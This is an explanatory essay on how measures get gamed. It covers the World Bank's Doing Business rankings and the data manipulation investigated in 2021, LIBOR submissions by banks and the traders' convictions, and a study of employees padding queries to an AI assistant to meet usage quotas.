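The figures behind the index were less precise than its ranking suggests. In 9 per cent of economies, only one or two experts answered the questions about starting a business. In 22 per cent, only one or two answered the questions about the rules that protect minority investors.

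The answers also described the law more than companies' experience of it. In its separate Enterprise Surveys, the Bank asks managers of real firms what has happened to them. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), a review that the Bank commissioned, cites a study that found almost no correlation across countries between the index and the surveys on how long it took to start a business. The surveys asked a different question, about operating licences, but a country's rank was still a poor guide to how long its firms waited.

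### Why governments cared

A country's rank could affect what investors, voters and donors thought of it. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that the index received more online media coverage between 2010 and 2017 than seven similar indices combined. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of the index's indicators to decide which countries to fund. The Bank's staff cited the indicators in projects worth $15.5 billion in loans.

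Leaders turned their countries' rank into a target. In 2012 Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia should rise from 120th to 50th by 2015 and to 20th by 2018. The Bank had intended this kind of competition. In a 2005 paper, its staff defended a single ranking by arguing that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

To test whether a rank influences investors, Doshi and colleagues surveyed 150 investment professionals in the United States. All of them read the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income per head in an unnamed emerging economy, which was India. One group also read that the country ranked 30th, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third group saw no rank. All the participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

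People who saw the rank of 30 gave ratings 1.1 points higher than those who saw 130. People who saw no rank also gave ratings about one point higher than those who saw 130, with no clear difference from those who saw 30. A bad rank therefore put investors off more than a good one attracted them. Real investors have far more than four facts, so the experiment does not show how much investment a country would lose. But it suggests that governments' fear of a low rank is reasonable.

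### Did ranking change regulation?

Doshi and colleagues also compared the four measures of starting a business in 134 countries before and after the full ranking began in 2006. All four were lower afterwards than expected from the countries' earlier results, but most had already been falling. Once the researchers allowed for that trend, costs were about 5 per cent lower and procedures about 2 per cent lower, and chance could explain both differences. They found no clear change from the trend in time or minimum capital. The Bank had published scores since 2002 and a list of the best and worst performers in 2005, so some governments had probably reacted before 2006.

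They also present evidence that governments acted to improve their position in the index. By 2015 about 50 countries had committees that used it to plan reforms.

| | Countries with a committee | Countries without |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year, 2007–2014 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank over the period | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The two groups started with similar ranks and incomes, but the committees may not have caused all of the difference between them. Governments that were keen on reform may have been more likely to set up a committee, and the researchers did not know when each committee began. The last row is the most informative because it suggests that countries with committees chose reforms that counted for more in the ranking.

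### Reforms that helped firms and reforms that helped the score

Some countries rose in the index because they made it easier to do business. The share of countries requiring fewer than six procedures to start a business grew from 13 per cent in 2002 to half by 2014. It is less clear how much firms gained. Alfaro and colleagues found that most of the research behind the index showed only that countries with better scores also had better results, such as less corruption or more lending. Only one paper examined whether results improved when scores did. They also cite a review by two World Bank economists, Miriam Bruhn and David McKenzie, of a decade of efforts to make registration cheaper and simpler. Most of these reforms increased the number of registered firms modestly or not at all.

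A government could also raise its score by improving only what the Bank measured. The Bank looked at one city in most countries, so a faster registry there raised the national score even if companies elsewhere waited as long as before. The Bank also counted the fastest legal route if that gave a better score after including any extra fee. If registration took 30 days, or five for companies that paid more, the Bank could record five days and the higher cost, even though companies that could not afford the fee still waited 30 days.

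India's government followed the index closely in its campaign to improve the country's ranking. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, promised to raise India from 142nd place into the top 50. About a month after he announced the campaign, the industry department published 46 proposals that matched the Bank's indicators almost exactly. The government adopted many of them, and cut the official time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also scored India's states on a 98-point plan and published the results. Modi's finance minister then used Bihar's low score to attack the state's leader shortly before an election there.

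Following the index closely is not always gaming, because an entrepreneur who can register a business in a day benefits regardless of the government's motive. Alfaro and colleagues report that some countries tried to raise their rank with little effort by adjusting minor technical points. But Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it, though countries often made the easier reforms first.

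### Chile and the changing method

A country's rank could also move because the Bank changed how it calculated the index. Chile fell from 34th in the 2014 edition to 57th in the 2017 edition, then rose to 55th. Over the same years the Bank added measures such as the reliability of electricity and the legal treatment of women.

In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that changes in method had given a false impression of Chile's business climate, and apologised to the country. He also hinted at a political motive, since Chile's rank had dropped under a socialist president, Michelle Bachelet. Bachelet asked for an investigation because such rankings "impact investment and countries' development" (Financial Tribune, *Chile Censures World Bank Bias*). Within days of the interview Romer withdrew the hint and wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulation.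 He left the Bank later that month.

Romer recalculated the ranking in *Doing Business*, a post on his website, using only the measures available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. Chile then fell by five places, not 21. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, went back to 2006. Chile's published rank fell during Bachelet's first term, rose under her conservative successor and fell again when she returned. These swings mostly disappeared when Sandefur and Wadhwa kept the measures and the list of countries constant. Most other countries' ranks changed much less under their method.

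Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the index, replied that the changes came partly from a 2013 expert review, according to Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018). Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the Bank, argued in the World Bank's *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business* that the Bank had consulted widely and that the new measures improved the index. Sandefur later agreed that the changes were meant as improvements and said he had seen no direct evidence of malice.

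Devarajan also said the Bank discouraged people from comparing ranks across a change of method. He thereby largely conceded the critics' point, because Chile's fall was then little evidence about its laws. When an index changes its method, its makers can also publish the previous year's ranks under the new method, so readers can see how much of a country's change in rank comes from the new method.

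### How far did India climb?

India rose from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition, and the Bank announced the "jump" in the headline of a press release. Modi cited it as proof of his reforms. Sandefur and Wadhwa calculated the rise in other ways in the Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India’s Rise* (2018) and related posts.

| Basis of comparison | Places India rose |
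|---|---|
| Ranks as first published | 30 |
| The Bank's revised data for the 2017 edition | 23 |
| Constant measures and countries | 7 |
| All measures, linked where the method changed | 5 |

They linked the old and new methods using years for which the Bank had published scores under both. In 2014, for example, India scored 81.25 for access to credit under the old method and 65 under the new one. They multiplied its later credit scores by 81.25/65, or 1.25, so that the change of method would not look like a change in India. The first version of this calculation left out some parts of the index, which a reader noticed. The table gives the corrected figure.

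Sandefur and Wadhwa thought that adding countries had affected India's rank more than the new measures had. Devarajan answered that the Bank had added only one country in four years, Somalia, which ranked last. A country in last place cannot change the rank of those above it, so added countries are a weak explanation for India's recent jump. He also pointed out that India had made eight reforms in one year, more than almost any other country.

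Sandefur accepted that India had made real reforms, but in a reply published by the Center for Global Development he showed that the Bank had revised India's earlier data before issuing the press release. With the corrected figures, India would have started at 123rd, so seven of the 30 places came from comparing the new ranking with an outdated one. Modi's government could claim all 30 places and had no reason to check the figure. How many of the other 23 reflect reform depends on how one treats the new measures.

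### Pressure on the people who compiled the index

World Bank staff changed China's data under pressure from their superiors three months before the Bank answered Romer's criticism by stating that "objective data is not subject to political influence" (World Bank, 2018).

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China's support mattered. China ranked 78th, and its officials repeatedly told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that this rank did not reflect their reforms. In October the final draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th. China had improved but fell because other countries near it had improved more, as can also happen in the hospital league tables.

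Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, describe what happened next. They were lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate. They interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees and reviewed 80,000 documents. According to their findings, the Bank's staff considered three ways to raise China's rank:

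- Adding Hong Kong's data, which Kim's aides had asked staff to test, would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons.
- Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would have raised China's score, but also the scores of other countries where the Bank covered two cities.
- Changing three of China's data points, on starting a business, access to credit and taxes, raised its score by nearly one point and returned it to 78th.

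The Bank published the third version. Staff had looked for items that were open to reasonable doubt and could be changed without affecting other countries. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. Such a change is hard to detect afterwards because each new figure is defensible on its own. The fault is in choosing which figures to reconsider based on how they affect the rank.

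When the 2020 edition was prepared, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who had advised Georgieva in 2017, ran the department responsible for it. A draft list of the most improved countries put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told staff to move Jordan down. They checked Jordan's data, found it correct, and raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. The World Bank's *Most improved in Doing Business 2020* ranked Saudi Arabia first. Djankov also suspected that Azerbaijan's government had influenced the local experts. According to the investigators, he had staff leave out reforms on three topics, although their check had confirmed most of the country's data. Azerbaijan's score fell by nearly two points, and the country dropped off the list.

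### What those named replied

The investigators found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it.

Georgieva denied asking Djankov to work on the 2018 edition. The investigators believed the staff who said she had, partly because emails and building records showed that Djankov was involved. By 2021 she was head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In a statement quoted in Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*, she said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter that October, found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and expressed full confidence in her.

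Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition. He said that two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department had pushed to change Saudi Arabia's data. Those officials denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place. He defended the decision about Azerbaijan as correct but said that a manager on the team had made it. The investigators did not accuse any government, including China's, of misconduct.

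### Why the staff complied

Many employees told the investigators that they feared for their jobs. Some worked on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States if they lost their jobs. An internal audit found that managers had pressured nine of 15 staff to manipulate data, according to *External review finds deeper rot in World Bank Doing Business rankings*.

In 2019 Djankov brought in a new method for scoring investor protection weeks before the 2020 edition came out, after learning it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff said the Bank never announced and applied a new method in the same edition, but none could point to a written rule, which made the change harder to refuse.

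Like the central banks in Goodhart's account, the Bank also had its own stake in flattering figures, because it needed capital and fees from the governments it was judging. It sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on how to improve the conditions that the index measured. The advice looked worth buying when a client rose in the ranking, and employees complained that colleagues who sold advice lobbied them on clients' behalf.

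The Bank paused the index in August 2020 and abolished it on 16 September 2021, when it released the investigators' report. Alfaro and colleagues had just recommended keeping the data but dropping the overall ranking, which they thought invited outside interference. They also advised the Bank to survey real firms, count useful public services as well as the costs of regulation, and publish the experts' answers without their names.

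### B-READY

The Bank soon promised a replacement. *Death of Doing Business report greatly exaggerated* (2021), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank, called it a rebranding. The new index, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The 2025 edition covered 101, and the Bank planned to cover most of the world in the third edition in 2026.

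B-READY covers ten topics, from opening a business to closing an insolvent one. It scores each topic separately on the quality of the regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how well both work in practice. Countries earn some points for rules that protect workers, consumers or the environment, even if these rules cost companies money. This partly addresses the old complaint that the Bank treated regulation mainly as a burden.

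The Bank still relies on experts for questions of law, but it now combines their answers with data from the Enterprise Surveys. Nordqvist (2026), in *World Bank survey finds a wide gap in business innovation across economies*, reports that the first complete cycle of these surveys ran from 2023 to 2026 and covered 164 economies. A government can quickly change a regulation or lobby a few lawyers, but it cannot easily control what a large sample of managers say about their own firms.

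Surveys have weaknesses too. Suppose 40 per cent of 150 randomly chosen firms report long delays. The true share could plausibly be from 32 to 48 per cent, so a small change in the score may be due to chance. If the Bank surveys a country only once in each cycle, a reform may also take years to show up in the score, which gives politicians less reason to reform before an election.

B-READY has no overall ranking, so a president can no longer promise to reach 30th place. The Bank also publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can check its calculations, which would make late changes like those to China's data easier to notice. However, anyone can average the published scores into a league table, and governments may still aim at the topics that are easiest to improve. Trade unions, which had long objected to how the old index treated labour laws, have also criticised how the new one treats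 them.

Dropping the ranking may also weaken the motive to reform. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a review of the old index by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, stressed that rankings strongly motivate governments. The Bank had made a similar argument in 2013 when it rejected advice to abolish the rankings, saying that they attracted interest and gave it an opening to discuss policy.

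## LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark run by banks

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a set of interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. The British Bankers' Association (BBA), the banks' trade association, published it every working day for ten currencies and 15 loan lengths, from overnight to one year. The banks supplied LIBOR's figures themselves, whereas governments that wanted a better *Doing Business* rank had to lobby the people who compiled that index.

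Companies, banks and public authorities wrote LIBOR into contracts so that interest payments would follow the market. A company might borrow for five years at three-month LIBOR plus one percentage point, and its interest rate would change every three months. LIBOR was also used in some mortgages and in many interest-rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays LIBOR on it. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion used the benchmark. Most of this money was never lent, because the parties to a swap exchange only the interest.

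### How banks set the rate

The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012), in which Britain's financial regulator at the time fined Barclays £59.5 million, describes how LIBOR was set. Each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks just before 11 a.m. in London. It did not need to have borrowed anything that day, so the estimate was a matter of judgement. The data company Thomson Reuters collected the estimates and checked them for gross errors. For the dollar rate, which had a panel of 16 banks until 2011, it discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

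Suppose the 16 banks honestly submit 2.01 per cent, 2.02 per cent and so on up to 2.16 per cent. The middle eight run from 2.05 to 2.12 per cent and average 2.085 per cent. If the bank at 2.05 per cent submits 2.20 per cent instead, Thomson Reuters discards its figure as one of the four highest. But the 2.13 per cent submission takes its place in the middle eight, and the average rises to 2.095 per cent. A hundredth of a percentage point on $10 billion is $1 million a year, so a bank that receives LIBOR on that sum for three months gains $250,000.

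| Figures submitted | Published average | Gain on $10 billion over three months |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 honest | 2.085% | – |
| Bank at 2.05% submits 2.20% | 2.095% | $250,000 |
| Bank at 2.05% submits 5.00% | 2.095% | $250,000 |
| Bank at 2.16% submits 2.20% | 2.085% | 0 |
| Four lowest banks all submit 2.20% | 2.125% | $1,000,000 |

Discarding the highest and lowest figures protected the rate against an extreme submission such as 5 per cent, but not against a slightly false one. Submitting 2.20 instead of 2.05 per cent would have raised the average by about the same amount if all 16 figures had been counted.

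A BBA committee oversaw the process, and the banks that submitted figures had a large part in that oversight. According to HM Treasury's review, the committee did not publish its membership, and nobody routinely compared the banks' estimates with their actual loans. The BBA also lobbied for the banks it was supposed to supervise. British law did not treat submitting to LIBOR as a regulated activity, so the Financial Services Authority had no specific rules for it.

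### Requests from traders

Banks' incentive to submit a high or low figure came from their own contracts, since nobody paid them for the figure itself. Traders at Barclays held swaps and other derivatives that gained or lost value with LIBOR, and they could ask the colleagues who submitted the bank's figures for help. The Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 requests for particular dollar LIBOR figures between January 2005 and May 2009. Two traders said they wanted Barclays "kicked out" of the average, which is how the bank at 2.05 per cent moves the rate in the example.

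In March 2006 a trader asked for a low three-month figure because the desk had about $80 billion of contracts that depended on the coming Monday's rate. That Monday, a submitter wrote, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90 instead of 4.91 per cent. If all $80 billion was in three-month contracts that gained from a lower rate, a fall of 0.01 percentage points in the published average would have been worth $2 million. If Barclays' figure stayed among the middle eight, which were averaged, cutting it by 0.01 points would have lowered the average by an eighth of that amount, worth $250,000.

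The regulator compared 111 of the dollar requests with the rates Barclays then submitted. About 70 per cent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 per cent were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. Some would have matched by chance, but submitters often agreed in writing to help.

Barclays' traders also asked traders at other banks for help at least 63 times, including 56 times over EURIBOR, a similar benchmark for the euro. EURIBOR's panel had at least 40 banks, so a single bank usually had less influence on it than on LIBOR. One trader spent two months preparing a joint attempt to lower EURIBOR on 19 March 2007, and afterwards said that "the trick is you must not do this alone".

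The traders wanted a high rate on some days and a low one on others, so their efforts could partly cancel out over a year and have little effect on the long-run average. The regulator concluded that the requests had affected Barclays' submissions and created a risk of manipulating the published rates. That finding does not establish whether the published rates moved, or by how much.

### Looking safe in a crisis

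The financial crisis gave banks another motive to submit false figures. Each bank's figure was public, and a high one could suggest that other banks were afraid to lend to that bank. On 3 September 2007 the news agency Bloomberg reported that Barclays had submitted the highest three-month figures for sterling, euros and dollars, and asked what was happening at the bank. Senior executives worried about the publicity, and less senior managers told submitters to lower their figures. Submitting a figure below the bank's real borrowing cost became known as lowballing.

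On 29 November 2007 a Barclays submitter saw one-month dollar loans on offer at 5.60 per cent and planned to submit 5.50. Managers feared bad press and overruled the submitter, so Barclays submitted 5.30 per cent, the same as the next highest bank. Either figure would have been among the four that Thomson Reuters discarded, so the change affected only how Barclays looked, not the published average.

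Lowballing could also distort the average. On 14 March 2008, when the American investment bank Bear Stearns was close to collapse, only one bank submitted a higher one-month dollar figure than Barclays. On the next working day managers told submitters to match the market, and eight banks submitted higher figures than Barclays, so its figure was among the middle eight that counted towards the average. A month later a submitter said "I'm as guilty as hell" when telling a manager that Barclays would be paying about 2.98 per cent to borrow while submitting 2.74 per cent.

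If most banks lowball, discarding the extremes no longer helps, because the remaining figures are too low as well. Barclays believed that its rivals were submitting unrealistically low figures. From September 2007 to the end of 2008, its own three-month dollar figure was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89 per cent of the time. That is consistent with its belief, but also with Barclays being a riskier borrower than most of its rivals.

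### Who bore the cost

A bank that submitted a false figure kept its trading profit or its reputation, while much of the cost fell on people with no say in the rate. In the example, whoever owes the bank LIBOR on the $10 billion pays the $250,000.

The same false figure changed payments between people who had no dealings with the bank. A higher LIBOR cost borrowers money and benefited their lenders, while lowballing did the opposite, so some outsiders gained by accident. But all of them had agreed to a market rate and got a distorted one. Lowballing also hid signs of trouble at the banks when investors and regulators most needed to see them.

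Fines can make a bank bear the cost afterwards, but they have to allow for undetected cases. If a bank gains $250,000 each time it cheats and regulators catch one case in 100, the fine for each one caught must be at least $25 million to remove the expected profit. As well as its British fine, Barclays agreed to pay $200 million to the American derivatives regulator and $160 million under a settlement with the Department of Justice, according to the Financial Services Authority's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings*.

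### Do self-governing systems fail?

In HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published*, the minister Greg Clark concluded that "the self-regulation of LIBOR has failed". The evidence supports that conclusion, but it does not show that self-regulation always fails.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied resources that many people share and can use up, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found communities that had looked after such resources for a long time, although many scholars had assumed that users would ruin them without government control or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she proposed eight design principles that these communities tended to have in common.

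*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 later studies. It also examines 77 cases to see whether successful communities met each condition and failing ones did not. For every condition, at least twice as many cases supported Ostrom's account as contradicted it. Theoretical studies were more critical than those based on field evidence. The cases don't establish that the conditions cause success, since people who already trust one another may find it easier to set up rules and monitoring.

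LIBOR met few of the conditions:

| Ostrom's condition | LIBOR |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The panels had clear members, but most people who depended on the rate were outside them |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | A bank could profit from a false figure at other people's expense |
| Those affected help to make the rules | The banks that submitted figures dominated the oversight |
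| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Nobody routinely checked estimates against actual loans |
| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences | The BBA had doubtful power to punish banks and published no penalties |
| Government lets users make their own rules | Met, since the government left LIBOR to the banks |
| Several layers of government for a resource that is part of a larger system | No public body had direct authority over submissions |

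The remaining condition, a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, would have helped little here because most of the people who lost money did not know they had anything to dispute.

Cox and colleagues explain that boundaries around a shared resource matter partly because they help make users bear the consequences of their own use. Fishers who take too much this year, for example, catch less next year. The banks also shared a resource they could use up: trust in LIBOR. But HM Treasury's review found that use of the benchmark had not noticeably declined even after the scandal, because its users had no obvious alternative. The banks could therefore abuse that trust without quickly losing the business that depended on it.

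The BBA had a chance to correct the problem in 2008, when it consulted the banks after the *Wall Street Journal* reported doubts about LIBOR. The manager who replied for Barclays had been telling submitters to lower their figures, but did not mention this. The BBA announced that all the banks were confident that their submissions reflected their true borrowing costs, and kept the existing process. Barclays resumed lowballing when the crisis worsened that September.

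Outside supervision did not work well either. In April 2008 a Barclays manager told the Financial Services Authority that, if banks had been understating LIBOR, Barclays was "part of the pack". The regulator's internal audit later concluded that the regulator should have considered that understatement was likely. It attributed this failure to preoccupation with the financial crisis and to LIBOR not being a regulated activity.

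### Control by shared norms

*Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) offers another way to judge when self-government can work. It distinguishes forms of control by how much people's goals conflict and how hard it is to judge their performance. Markets suit cases where goals conflict but performance is easy to judge. Safelite, for example, could pay installers for each windscreen because it could trace bad work to the person who did it. Bureaucracies, with their rules and supervisors, suit moderate goal conflict and moderate difficulty in judging performance. Clans, groups whose members have come to share the same goals, suit work that is hard to judge, because their members want to do it well even when nobody can check it. Drucker's management by self-control relies on a similar hope that people will want to do their work well.

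A bank's estimate of its borrowing cost was hard to judge, especially when banks had almost stopped lending to one another for longer than overnight. That made clan control, which relies on shared norms, attractive. But it meant that LIBOR depended on the honesty of traders and worried executives, whose goals conflicted sharply with setting an accurate rate.

The norms that Barclays' staff shared encouraged them to do each other favours. When a trader asked for particular figures, a submitter replied, "For you…anything." At least 12 of the dollar requests came from former Barclays traders who had moved to other banks, one of whom promised champagne in return. Closer ties among these people would probably have made the problem worse.

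### From estimates to transactions

The Treasury's review, led by Martin Wheatley of the Financial Services Authority, advised reforming LIBOR instead of abolishing it. Wheatley feared that a sudden replacement would destabilise markets and lead to lawsuits over existing contracts. His ten-point plan included these changes:

- A new administrator would take over from the BBA.
- The law would regulate LIBOR and make it a crime to manipulate the rate.
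- Banks would use records of actual transactions to support their estimates, and the BBA would drop currencies and loan lengths with too few transactions.
- The BBA would wait three months before publishing each bank's figures.

The delay would give banks less reason to submit falsely low figures, because a high figure would no longer alarm investors the same day. It would also make it harder for colluding banks to check that their partners had done as promised, although journalists would have to wait just as long to spot suspicious figures. According to HM Treasury, the government endorsed all the recommendations.

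Reform could not fix the shortage of transactions behind LIBOR. About 94 per cent of the swaps and floating-rate notes in the review's figures used three-month or six-month rates, but banks made few unsecured loans to one another for that long. All versions of LIBOR ended in 2024, according to LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025), though EURIBOR continues. The main replacements use overnight transactions, which are much more common. The dollar replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is based on loans backed by American government bonds. The sterling replacement, the Sterling Overnight Index Average (SONIA), is based on unsecured overnight borrowing.

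To raise such a rate, a bank has to make real trades at bad prices. Suppose the rate is a plain average of $100 billion of overnight loans. A bank that borrows $10 billion at 0.1 percentage points above the market raises the average by 0.01 points and overpays by about $28,000. Contracts usually combine the overnight rates for the whole period, so raising one day's rate adds only about $2,800 to the bank's income on a $10 billion position. The bank would profit only if its position were larger than the $100 billion market. The same rise in three-month LIBOR, on the day a contract's rate was set, would have earned it $250,000 on the $10 billion position without any trade. The actual formulas for overnight rates also limit the effect of extreme prices.

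Overnight rates reflect little of the risk of lending to a bank for three months, so in a crisis a bank's own borrowing costs may rise while the interest it receives on loans tied to these rates does not.

### The traders' convictions

In 2015 a British jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former trader, of conspiring to manipulate LIBOR. He received a 14-year sentence, which judges later cut to 11. Carlo Palombo, who had traded at Barclays, received four years in 2019 over EURIBOR. In a similar case, however, an American appeal court then rejected the theory that a bank had "one true rate". It held that a figure within the range a bank could legitimately submit was not false, even if a trader's interests had influenced it. That ruling led a British review body to send both men's cases back to the courts (HSF Kramer, *UK Supreme Court quashes LIBOR and EURIBOR convictions*, 2025).

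The Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions in July 2025, for reasons set out in the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). At Hayes's trial, the judge had told the jury that a figure could not be a genuine answer if the submitter had given any thought to trading advantage. Suppose a bank could borrow at anything from 2.04 to 2.06 per cent, and a trader asks for 2.06. Under the judge's direction, submitting 2.06 would be false if the submitter had considered the request at all. The Supreme Court held that a figure is false only if it does not represent the submitter's genuine opinion, and that this is for a jury to decide. The jury may, but need not, treat a trading motive as evidence that the opinion was not genuine. The court found the same basic error in Palombo's trial.

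The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and it did not find that he had acted honestly. It also did not review the regulators' findings against banks, which concerned standards of market conduct.

Some of Barclays' submissions would still be hard to defend under this test. The submitter who chose 4.90 per cent had just written that Barclays should submit 4.91. But another submitter told the regulator that market data could justify the bank's figures even on days when traders' requests might have influenced them, and a jury would have to decide whether to believe that. A submission of 2.74 per cent from a bank paying about 2.98 is harder to explain as an honest choice within a range.

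The Serious Fraud Office announced in its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) that it would not seek a retrial, so no jury will decide the question for Hayes or Palombo. According to IFR, the office had successfully prosecuted nine people for rigging benchmark rates, including Hayes and Palombo, and two of the nine had pleaded guilty. By the end of August 2025 the office had reviewed the cases of six other people and concluded that the ruling could also apply to five of them.

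## Workplace targets for using AI

In 2025 and 2026 many companies began measuring how much their employees used artificial intelligence (AI), and some set usage targets or ranked staff by usage. The companies wanted better and faster work, but managers can rarely tell whether an AI assistant improved a sales pitch or a piece of software. The assistant's logs, however, record exactly how many questions each employee asked. Some companies therefore counted questions, while others counted tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI developers measure and charge for use. Running up the count for its own sake became known as "tokenmaxxing".

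The most detailed evidence comes from a company in China, whose logs contain the full text and time of every question. The logs record the gaming itself, which makes them more direct evidence than the written requests that allowed regulators to show how traders had tried to influence LIBOR.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a large, unnamed medical-device company. On 1 March 2025, the company gave about 5,000 employees outside production an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. Yet by the end of the month, only 14.8 per cent of these employees had sent it a query.

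On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of them to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short received a formal warning the first time and, after repeated failures, a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. The share of employees who had tried the assistant was 46 per cent by the end of April and 59.1 per cent by the end of June.

The order applied to every branch at once, so there is no comparison group to show how many people would have tried the assistant anyway. But twice as many people first used it in April as in March, when it was new, so the order probably accounts for much of the increase. Four in ten employees had never used it by the end of June, despite the threat of a fine.

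Those who did use it mostly aimed for the target. Among employees who sent any queries in a month, 12 per cent sent exactly 200, and only 5 per cent sent more than 220. They also left many of their queries until late in the month. Each working day early in the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, compared with 7 or 8 per cent for each of the last few days.

The researchers had an AI model sort employees' queries by how closely they related to the employee's work. The model saw each query's text and the employee's job, but not the date or the target in force. Three people independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen queries, and the model's labels agreed closely with theirs. The sample queries the researchers gave the model to illustrate personal or off-task use included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3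 in fish.

Under the 200-query target, 31 per cent of queries were either off-task or exact repeats of the same employee's earlier queries that month. This figure is only a rough guide to the amount of gaming. It misses repeats with a word changed, and sensible work questions whose answers nobody read. It also counts some queries that were not gaming, since some people repeat a question to get a better answer, and beginners may learn about the assistant by asking off-task questions. But repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline, which suggests that most were made to fill the quota.

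### Lowering the target

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters halved the target. As at the job-training centres, the designers revised their measure after seeing it in use, but here they were responding to complaints and had not looked at what employees were typing.

Headquarters announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches applied it at once, while others treated it as a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched to 100 queries in July and eight more did so by December. The other 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year.

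The share of repeated or off-task queries fell from 31 to 18 per cent under the new target, but employees may also have cut useful queries. Someone who met each target exactly, with the average mix of queries, would have gone from 62 repeated or off-task queries to 18, and from 138 other queries to 82.

Because branches switched at different times, the researchers could run a better test, similar to the comparison of English hospitals with Scottish ones. They followed the same employees and compared the change in use at branches that had switched with the change over the same months at branches still enforcing the old target.

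The researchers estimated that the lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, about 30 per cent of the average. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26.0 of that reduction. Other queries fell by 2.7, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 14 to a rise of 7. Among these other queries, the most job-specific ones, such as those about a particular product and customer, rose by 11.5 a month.

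The averages conceal a difference between employees who had come close to 200 queries in at least one month under the old target and those who had not:

| Change in monthly queries | All employees | Had been near 200 | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −39.3 | −12.9 |
| Other queries | −2.7 | −20.0 | +14.3 |
| Total | −28.7 | −59.3 | +1.4 |

When the target fell from 200 to 100, employees who had been meeting the old one sent about 20 fewer work-related queries a month. Nobody knows how many of those queries had been useful, since employees can ask work-related questions just to fill a quota. The other employees sent more work-related queries than before, perhaps because 100 looked achievable to people who had given up on 200. First-time use also rose briefly when branches switched to the lower target.

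Branches were not randomly assigned to switch early or late, so the two groups might have differed in ways that affected the results. Gong and colleagues found no clear differences in staff or AI use before the switch, and AI use had followed similar trends in both groups. When they allowed each branch its own trend, the estimated fall in work-related queries grew to 8.7, but repeated or off-task queries still made up most of the decline.

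Bunching continued at the new target of 100 queries, which 11 per cent of active employees hit exactly. But a quarter now went more than 10 per cent past the target, compared with 5 per cent before, and the end-of-month rush was weaker. A manager who watched only total use would have seen it fall by nearly a third and might have concluded that the change had failed.

### Did less AI use raise sales?

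Using individual sales figures for more than 500 salespeople in eight branches, the researchers estimated that the lower target raised monthly sales by about 7 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 per cent. Leaving out any one branch made little difference to the estimate, but eight branches is a small sample, and a result for salespeople may not hold for engineers or administrators.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the gain came from salespeople spending less time filling the quota, using the assistant for better purposes, or no longer having to catch up on queries at the end of the month when they could have been selling. They could not separate these explanations, but the time saved looks too small to account for the gain. Salespeople sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month, which would have taken less than an hour at two minutes each.

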